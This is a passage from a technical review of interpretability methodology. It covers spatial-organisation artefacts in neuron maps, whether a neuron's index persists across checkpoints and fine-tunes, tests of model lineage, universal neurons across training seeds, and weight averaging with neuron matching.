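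*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also finds that the whole residual vectors of neighbouring layers in Llama and Qwen models often have a cosine similarity close to 1. It attributes this to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's vectors to point in similar directions whatever the text. According to *Write Back the Δ* (2026), adjacent states are very similar but the changes add up over many layers, which would look like a gradual transition from the top of a picture to the bottom. *DepthBench* (2026) reports a much less smooth structure across depth in two designs that alter the residual connections, as one would expect if those connections cause the continuity.

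Similarity between a residual coordinate's values in successive layers can produce a false positive. Suppose a map has one row for each of 32 layers and one column for each of 4,096 residual coordinates, and units count as neighbours if they touch horizontally or vertically. Nearly half of the neighbouring pairs are then the same coordinate in two successive layers. If these pairs have a correlation of 0.9 and horizontal neighbours are unrelated, Moran's I is about 0.44 for any order of the coordinates. Shuffling each layer separately destroys the vertical similarity and lowers the average Moran's I to about zero, so the stored order looks highly organised by comparison. Applying the same shuffle to every layer preserves the vertical similarity, and Moran's I stays at about 0.44.

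Calculating the statistic separately for pairs within a layer and pairs in different layers reveals this artefact. Only pairs within a layer provide evidence about the order of the coordinates. If each layer is a rectangle, as in Topo-Omni's sheet of 32 vision, 32 audio and 36 language layers, a coordinate's copy appears at the same place in the next rectangle rather than directly beside the original, so the map tends to repeat at regular intervals. MLP hidden units don't persist from layer to layer, so shuffling each layer separately is correct for them.

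A similar problem affects another of Fernando and Guitchounts' analyses. They plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change over depth and counted how often the path turned a full circle. The average was 10.7 turns, compared with about zero after they shuffled the order of the layers. But shuffling also destroys the accumulation of updates across layers. A running total of random updates would be a better comparison. It would probably turn in circles too, because a value moves right on such a plot while its rate of change is positive and left while that rate is negative.

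### Blocks built into the architecture

Topo-Omni's designers placed the vision and audio layers side by side on its sheet, with the language layers above them. When AlKhamissi and colleagues played voices without images, the vision part received no input and was inactive. A statistic for the whole sheet would therefore show a large uniform region, created by this layout, even if the units within each part were in random order.

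Attention heads and experts create the same effect on a smaller scale. In the combined attention output, the coordinates from one head share its attention weights. An expert's hidden units are all inactive on tokens the router sends elsewhere. If a researcher lists all the experts' units together, units from the same expert will be correlated whatever their order within that expert.

The remedy is to shuffle units only within their blocks and check whether any organisation remains. Suppose a layer has two heads of four units each, with values 6, 8, 5, 7 in the first and 1, 3, 2, 4 in the second.

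| Order of the units | Average difference between neighbours |
|---|---|
| Stored order | 2.57 |
| All eight units shuffled | 3 on average |
| Units shuffled within each head | 2 on average |

The stored order looks slightly organised compared with a full shuffle, but only because the two heads differ. Compared with a shuffle within heads, its neighbours are less alike than expected by chance.

Similarity stays level with distance within a block and drops suddenly at the boundary. A plot averaged over the whole layer can hide this drop, because more distant pairs are more likely to cross a boundary. With blocks of 128 units, the share of pairs k places apart in the same block is 1 − k/128, so average similarity declines in a straight line, as it does after smoothing with a simple average. Comparing pairs at the same distance that do and don't cross a boundary distinguishes the two artefacts.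 Smoothing affects both kinds of pair equally, whereas a block effect disappears in pairs that cross a boundary.

A researcher can also shuffle whole blocks, where the architecture allows it, to test whether neighbouring heads or experts are alike. Rotary dimensions can't be shuffled within a head because each pair has its own frequency, so a steady change from the first pair to the last may just reflect the frequencies. Binhuraib and colleagues avoided head boundaries by giving each layer of their model only one head, since an arrangement across several heads would not have been topographic.

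### Choices made after seeing the map

An ordinary layer is a list, so a researcher who wants a two-dimensional map has to choose the map's width. That choice determines which units are neighbours. The table shows how the neighbours of unit 6 change with the width when a list of 12 units is laid out row by row, not counting diagonal contact.

| Grid (rows × columns) | Neighbours of unit 6 |
|---|---|
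| 2 × 6 | 5, 12 |
| 3 × 4 | 2, 5, 7, 10 |
| 4 × 3 | 3, 5, 9 |
| 6 × 2 | 4, 5, 8 |

Only unit 5 is a neighbour in all four grids. A layer of 3,072 units can be arranged in 20 grids with at least two rows and two columns. If the tests on these grids were independent, a random order would have a 64% chance of giving at least one p-value below 0.05. The true chance is lower because the grids share most of their horizontal neighbours. Binhuraib and colleagues note that a topographic model could place its units in any one-, two- or three-dimensional arrangement, but they chose theirs before training. An ordinary model has no correct grid, so a pattern that appears at only one width is suspect unless something in the design explains that width.

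The choice of correlation threshold can reverse a conclusion. Truong and Hasson linked two units if the correlation between their activations exceeded a threshold, and measured the average distance between linked units on the grid. For the control networks, they placed the units on the grid at random. On one image dataset, the networks trained to have similar activations in neighbouring units had shorter distances than the control at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.6, but longer distances at 0.8. If they had reported only one threshold instead of six, their results could have supported either conclusion.

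A choice made late in the analysis isn't always a problem. AlKhamissi and colleagues loosened the significance threshold for the localizer about other people's beliefs from 0.001 to 0.05 because no units passed the stricter one. Whether units pass depends on their scores, not their positions, so the same reason would apply to every shuffled sheet and a permutation test would still be valid. The test would not be valid if they had chosen the threshold that gave the clearest clusters.

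AlKhamissi and colleagues' overview picture shows the largest cluster for each localizer. This is a reasonable illustration, but a test would need to compare each cluster with the largest one in each shuffled sheet. Truong and Hasson instead illustrate their results with maps from randomly selected networks.

After exploring the data, a researcher should fix the grid, neighbourhood, threshold and statistic, then repeat the test on new data. New stimuli guard against noise in the measurements. AlKhamissi and colleagues found selective units with some runs of their stimuli and measured the units' responses on other runs. Measuring them on the same runs would have exaggerated the effect. Even if no unit had a real preference, the 1% with the highest scores would average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on the runs used to select them, and about zero on the others.

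However, testing with new stimuli cannot rule out a chance arrangement. If three units that respond to French happen to be adjacent, they will still be adjacent when the researcher uses different texts. A network trained from a new seed is a better check, because ordinary training gives it a new arbitrary order. If the organisation is real, the second network should show the same kind, but not necessarily in the same place, since a topographic model can form its regions elsewhere on the sheet. If only one trained network is available, the researcher can instead test MLP layers they have not yet examined.

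### Two meanings of "positional"

Sometimes only the wording suggests organisation. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) describes "positional neurons" in Meta's OPT language models. These are MLP hidden units whose activity depends on where a token falls in the text, such as among the first few tokens, regardless of what the text says. The term does not refer to the unit's index in the layer.

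Voita and colleagues identify these units by mutual information, which measures how much a token's position reveals about whether the unit is active. A unit that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69, using natural logarithms. A unit that is active equally often at every position scores zero. They call a unit positional if it scores above 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such units together cover all the positions in a text. Renumbering the layer's units would not change their scores or the positions they cover.

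Other terms can cause the same confusion. Voita and colleagues found many inactive units in the "early" part of the network, meaning the early layers rather than low indices. The "spatial similarity" that Liu and colleagues measure ignores the neurons' order.

### What to check after a positive result

The first four checks usually need only activations the researcher has already recorded. Testing new stimuli requires running the model again, and testing a new seed requires training another model, so it makes sense to leave those checks until later.

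1. **Check the wording.** If "position" means a place in the text or a layer's depth, the result says nothing about the order of units.
2. **Shuffle the raw values and repeat the whole analysis.** If the shuffled data give a similar result, the processing created the pattern.
3. **Match the shuffle to the part of the model.** Use one order for the residual stream in all layers, and look at pairs within a layer separately.
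4. **Shuffle within heads, experts or other blocks.** If the pattern is no longer unusual, the architecture accounts for it.
5. **Fix all the choices and test new data.** Start with new stimuli, then use unexamined layers or a network trained from another seed.
6. **Look for a cause in how the developer made the weights.** Sorting, widening, fixed masks and spatial losses can all leave a real pattern in the order. A pattern from a single sorting step after training need not appear in a network from another seed, so failure to replicate there does not rule sorting out.

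## Does a neuron keep its index across training runs, checkpoints and fine-tuned copies?

Each new seed gives a network's hidden units a new arbitrary order, so there is no reason to expect unit 1,203 to have the same function in two networks trained from different seeds. But a researcher who finds a French unit at index 1,203 can usually find it at the same index in a later checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) or in a fine-tuned copy. The index therefore identifies the same unit across networks that descend from the same initial weights, even though the exchangeability theorem shows that a unit's position in the layer carries no information about its function after ordinary training.

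A neuron keeps its index during training because training changes the numbers in a weight matrix without moving them. After a training step, row 1,203 holds its old values plus small corrections. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, so it preserves the index too. A new run starts from fresh random weights, so the same index refers to a different neuron.

### Models that inherit their order

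Zhu and colleagues used inherited order to find out whether two language models have a common origin. Their test compares the models one MLP layer at a time:

1. Take the layer's up matrix from each model, with one row for each hidden unit.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row of one matrix and every row of the other.
3. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. A standard algorithm finds the best pairing.
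4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the indices of the paired units, and convert it to a p-value.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers with Fisher's method.

Steps 2 and 3 are an example of unit matching, which pairs units by similarity and ignores their indices. If every unit has the same index as its partner, the correlation is 1. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely and the correlation is close to zero. This holds as long as the units of one model are exchangeable, whatever happened to the other model. A second version of the test compares units by their activations on the same tokens instead of by their weights.

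Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. These form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related by fine-tuning. For all 69, both versions of the test gave p-values below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer to store. For the independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

| Model | Descends from Llama 2 7B? | p from weights | p from activations |
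|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 7B | No | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Yes | Too small to store | Too small to store |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | Too small to store | Too small to store |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | Too small to store | Too small to store |

Llemma, a model for mathematics, is a fine-tune of Code Llama, which is a fine-tune of Llama 2. Together, the two stages added 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of the number Llama 2 was trained on.

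A rough calculation suggests why the order survives so much training. Each row of the up matrix has 4,096 weights, so two unrelated rows have a cosine similarity near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.016. The best of 11,008 unrelated candidates would reach only about 0.06. If further training added a random change with five times the row's norm, the new row would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the old one, so the matching would probably still pair them.

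The test works even if only some units match. If one unit in ten had a partner at its own index and the rest had random partners, the correlation would be about 0.1. In a layer of 11,008 units, that gives a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, before counting the other 31 layers.

Similar outputs are a much weaker sign of common descent. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, and Meta trained the original Llama 7B separately, yet Code Llama's next-token predictions differ more from Llama 2's than the original Llama 7B's do. Zhu and colleagues also ran the weight test on larger models and confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Llama 2 70B. The test does not show which of two related models is the parent, or whether both were fine-tuned from a third.

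In a control experiment, similar training alone did not give two models a detectable common neuron order. Both models used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture and the same dataset, and differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. Comparisons after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82 for the weights and between 0.12 and 0.48 for the activations.

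In this result, the activations are more informative than the weights. Each of a unit's incoming weights applies to one coordinate of the residual stream, and the order of those coordinates is also arbitrary and differs between runs. Two units with the same function could therefore have unrelated rows of weights. Their activations on the same text would still be similar, so comparing activations could reveal a shared order.

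### Reordered copies

Anyone can hide that a model was fine-tuned from a particular parent by shuffling its hidden units, which takes almost no compute and leaves every output unchanged. Zhu and colleagues made disguised copies of several models by reordering units, rotating the residual stream and rescaling weights. When they compared Llama 2 7B with a disguised copy of itself, the p-values were 0.52 for the weights and 0.32 for the activations, much like those for unrelated models.

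One way to test whether two models are related is to match their hidden units twice, once by gate values and once by up values, and compare the two matchings. In a gated MLP, a unit's gate row and up row must move together to preserve the layer's function, so both matchings recover the same reordering if one model is a reordered copy of the other. There is no reason to expect the matchings to agree if the models are independent.

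Suppose a layer has four units, and in a reordered copy they are at indices 3, 1, 4 and 2. Compared with the original order 1, 2, 3, 4, the differences are 2, −1, 1 and −2, and their squares add up to 10. Spearman's rank correlation is therefore

1 − 6 × 10 / (4 × 15) = 0

and the test based on indices finds no relation at all. But matching by gate values gives 3, 1, 4, 2, and so does matching by up values, so the correlation between the two matchings is 1.

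This version gave values too small to store for every related pair, including the disguised copies. Unlike the first test, it isn't proven to give valid p-values, so Zhu and colleagues checked its results on the 141 independent pairs. Those results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be for independent pairs.

In a more drastic test, they replaced one MLP layer of Vicuna 7B with a randomly initialized layer twice as wide and trained it to imitate the old layer's outputs on random inputs. They did this separately for all 32 layers. The new units had no inherited indices, yet the double matching still linked every new layer to the corresponding layer of Llama 2. The weakest result, about 10⁻²⁶, came from the one layer that imitated the original poorly. Fefferman and Markel's theorem covers a different kind of network, but this result is also consistent with the idea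 that a layer's function largely determines its units but not their order.

### Pruned and spliced models

Pruning preserves many units but usually changes their indices. Llama 3.2 3B, which was pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, has 28 layers instead of 32, and 8,192 hidden units in each MLP instead of 14,336. Zhu and colleagues ran the double matching on every pair of layers, one from each model. Each of the smaller model's 28 layers had one clear counterpart in the larger model. The larger model's layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 had none, so Meta probably removed them. Layer 12 of the larger model became layer 11 of the smaller one, and the shift grew in later layers, so pruning can change a layer's number too.

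The matching also indicated which units Meta had kept in the first MLP. They came from the whole range of 14,336 indices, not just the first 8,192, so unit 5,000 of the smaller model is unlikely to be unit 5,000 of the larger one. If the pruning software kept the surviving units in their old order, unit 4,000 of the smaller layer would come from around index 7,000 of the larger, but this estimate would not hold if the software ranked them by importance. A researcher can distinguish these cases by calculating the rank correlation between matched units' indices in the two models.

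The layers of another pruned model, a 16-layer version of Llama 3.1 8B from Nvidia's Minitron series, matched the first 15 layers and the last layer of the original. In Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta pruned more heavily, only 13 of the 16 layers matched.

A model can also inherit another model's ordering in some parts but not in others. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model, took some of its layers from Mistral 7B. In the first block, the order of the query weights matched Mistral's (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁸⁹), but the order of the MLP's hidden units did not (p = 0.52 for the gate matrix and 0.72 for the up matrix).

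### Similar units at different indices

Independent training runs don't share an ordering of their units, but they may contain some of the same ones. In 2015, Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues studied what they called convergent learning by training copies of an image classifier from different seeds and pairing their units by activation. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022), Benzing, Schug and colleagues summarise this and two later studies as finding strong agreement in early layers and less in deeper ones.

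In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for units that recur across five GPT-2 models of the same size trained from different random seeds. They recorded the activations of every MLP hidden unit on 100 million tokens. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in each other model whose activations had the highest correlation with its own.

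With tens of thousands of candidates, the best correlation can be fairly high even if no single unit is a real counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing each layer of the other model with random mixtures of its units, which contain the same information but lie along different axes. A unit's excess correlation is its best correlation with a real unit minus its best correlation with a mixture, averaged over the four other models. They called a unit universal if this was above 0.5. For example, a unit whose best correlation with a real unit averages 0.8 is universal if its best correlation with a mixture averages 0.25, but not if it averages 0.4.

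In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 units (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Many of these units have a clear role. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, another is active in medical texts, and several respond to a particular letter of the alphabet. A unit with a good match in one run tended to have good matches in every run.

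Gurnee and colleagues also found that a unit's best match tends to lie at a similar depth in the other model. Its layer number therefore gives some idea of where to look, but its index doesn't. Each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 hidden units, so even if every universal unit had its counterpart in the same layer, we would expect only about 0.3 same-index matches by chance among the 1,253 universal units.

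*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compares these units across five GPT-2 small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, using 5 million tokens. The choice of threshold affects the result much more than the amount of training does.

| Training steps | Units with excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
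| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Nandan and colleagues could follow each unit by its index between checkpoints of the same run. More than 80% of the units that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and more than 90% were in two of the last layers. So the index remained a useful name for these units, although a unit could in principle stay universal while changing its role. These figures also exclude the roughly 95% of units that were not universal to begin with, whose roles may be less stable.

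They also report that switching off all the universal units disturbed the model's predictions far more than switching off all the others. This is surprising, because it implies that the model hardly needs the great majority of its MLP units. The experiment would be worth repeating with equal numbers of units from each group, matched for output size.

These percentages depend on the baseline as well as the threshold. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the percentage may be lower in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small because the baseline is subtracted. If the best correlation with a mixture grows faster with model size than the best correlation with a real unit, the excess shrinks even when the larger model has equally good matches. The percentages are therefore better for comparing units within a model than for comparing models of different sizes.

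Similar results hold for the features of sparse autoencoders. *From Plato to Aristotle* cites 2026 work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained from different seeds shared only some of their features. It also cites other work, which found that features without a consistent match still tend to lie in subspaces that recur across runs. Two runs can therefore represent much the same information even where their individual features differ.

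Recurring units could in principle mislead the double matching of Zhu and colleagues. If two independent models each have a unit for commas, the gate matching and the up matching may both pair these units. If this happened for 4% of the units in a layer of 11,008, the correlation between the matchings would be about 0.04, or four standard deviations, and the models would appear related. The independent pairs gave ordinary values, which suggests that far fewer than 4% of their units had a clear counterpart. This also weakens the evidence from the two OLMo runs, because a shared order is hard to detect if few units have counterparts.

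### Averaging two networks

Averaging the weights of two networks index by index works only if each index holds similar units in both. The three-unit example network and its reordered copy, which has units 1 and 3 swapped, show what goes wrong otherwise. Each entry gives a unit's incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight.

| Index | Original | Reordered copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 3) | (2, −1, −1) | (1.5, −0.5, 1) |
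| 2 | (−1, 1, 2) | (−1, 1, 2) | (−1, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (2, −1, −1) | (1, 0, 3) | (1.5, −0.5, 1) |
| Output at x = 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The two networks compute the same function, but their average computes a different one, because averaging replaces the two swapped units with two copies of their mixture. Matching the units before averaging would pair (1, 0, 3) with (1, 0, 3), and the average would be the original network.

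Researchers measure the damage by following the straight line between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and recording how far the loss rises above the level expected from the two ends. This is the loss barrier:

barrier = the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of E(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λE(θ₁) + (1 − λ)E(θ₂)]

The plain average is the point where λ = ½. According to Chijiwa's summary of earlier work, the barrier tends to be low between two runs that start from the same initial weights and see the data in the same order early in training, and is generally high without a shared start. The condition about early data suggests that shared initial weights alone don't guarantee shared roles, because two runs can diverge before their units settle into particular functions.

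In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the neurons can remove most of the barrier between any two networks trained with SGD, so that the loss doesn't rise significantly along the line between them. Git Re-Basin, a 2022 method by Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues, searches for such an ordering by making the two networks' weights as close as possible. Reordering one layer also reorders the columns of the next layer's weight matrix, so the best order for each layer depends on its neighbours. The method therefore finds the best order for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and goes through the layers repeatedly.

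Lim and colleagues found that Git Re-Basin removed 38% of the increase in loss after averaging for standard ResNets, and 81% for ResNets eight times wider.

Benzing and colleagues found the same effect of width in fully connected networks. They trained pairs of networks to classify small pictures of clothing, matched the units by their activations, and averaged the weights. Matching greatly reduced the barrier at every width and removed it in wide enough networks.

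A simplified case suggests why width helps. Suppose each unit has only one incoming weight, drawn at random between −1 and 1. The weights at the same index in two networks differ by 0.67 on average. If each layer has 10,000 units and we pair the two networks' weights in order from lowest to highest, the typical difference falls to about 0.01. Real units have hundreds or thousands of incoming weights, so close partners are much harder to find, but a wider layer still offers more candidates. Chijiwa proves a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the layer is wide enough, some relabelling of its units very probably makes the two networks' gradients almost the same at the start of training.

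Benzing and colleagues then applied the pairing they had found after training to the networks' initial weights. When they relabelled one untrained network to match the other and averaged the two, the result classified pictures significantly better than chance. This supports the earlier point that the random initial weights determine which index ends up with which function.

Benzing and colleagues found that matching usually left a noticeable barrier between convolutional networks, even wide ones, and that the barrier grew when they trained with a high learning rate. Averaging the relabelled initial weights of these networks also gave results little better than chance. The remaining barrier could mean that the runs learned different units, or that the method missed a better relabelling. Checking every relabelling is impossible, so a failed search doesn't refute the conjecture by Entezari and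 colleagues for these networks, but Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a small counterexample to the conjecture with artificial data.

In transformers, the residual streams of two independent runs may differ by a rotation as well as a reordering, so comparing weights can give misleading similarities unless the researcher aligns the streams first, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* does. In gated layers, the up rows of two equivalent units can also have opposite signs, which gives them a cosine similarity of −1. Matching units by their activations avoids the residual stream problem but not the sign problem.

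Chijiwa uses matching to transfer training from one network to another. The method takes the weight changes from a finished run, relabels them to suit a second network's initial weights, and adds them to those weights. The second network then performs well above chance before any training of its own, and learns faster afterwards. In modern architectures, however, the relabelled changes only weakly resemble those that the second network's own training produces, and the resemblance may disappear after hundreds of steps.

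In the 1990s, researchers who evolved neural networks with genetic algorithms ran into the same problem, which they called the competing conventions problem or the permutation problem. A genetic algorithm can build a new network from some of one parent's units and the rest of another's. If it takes index 1 from the original example network and indices 2 and 3 from the reordered copy, the new network has two units with weights (1, 0, 3) and none with (2, −1, −1), so its output at x = 2 is 12 instead of 3. NEAT, an algorithm Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, gives each new connection a permanent number when it first appears and uses these numbers to match the parents' connections. The numbers identify connections by shared ancestry, as indices do for neurons in fine-tuned models.

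### How to refer to a unit

A reference to a unit should give the model, the checkpoint, the layer, the part of the model and the index, for example "Llama 3.1 8B, released base weights, layer 14, MLP hidden unit 1,203". It should also specify whether counting starts at 0, as in most software, or at 1. The part of the model is needed because the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B also has a coordinate 1,203.

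In a later checkpoint or a fine-tuned copy, a researcher can start with the same index but should check that the unit still behaves the same way. If someone may have pruned, merged or reordered the copy, it helps to compare the unit's weights with those at the same index in the parent. A cosine similarity near 1 confirms that the index still refers to the same unit. If the similarities are near zero throughout the layer, the researcher needs to match the units again.

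An index should never be carried over to an independent run. To find the French unit's counterpart there, a researcher should record both models' activations on the same texts, choose the unit whose activations correlate best with the original's, and measure that correlation again on new texts. The second measurement is needed because the best of thousands of candidates will look better on the texts used to select it. The researcher might then report that unit 1,203 of run A corresponds to unit 2,977 of run B, with a correlation of 0.8 on new texts. The search may well find no counterpart, since most units in the GPT-2 studies had no match that met the threshold for universality.
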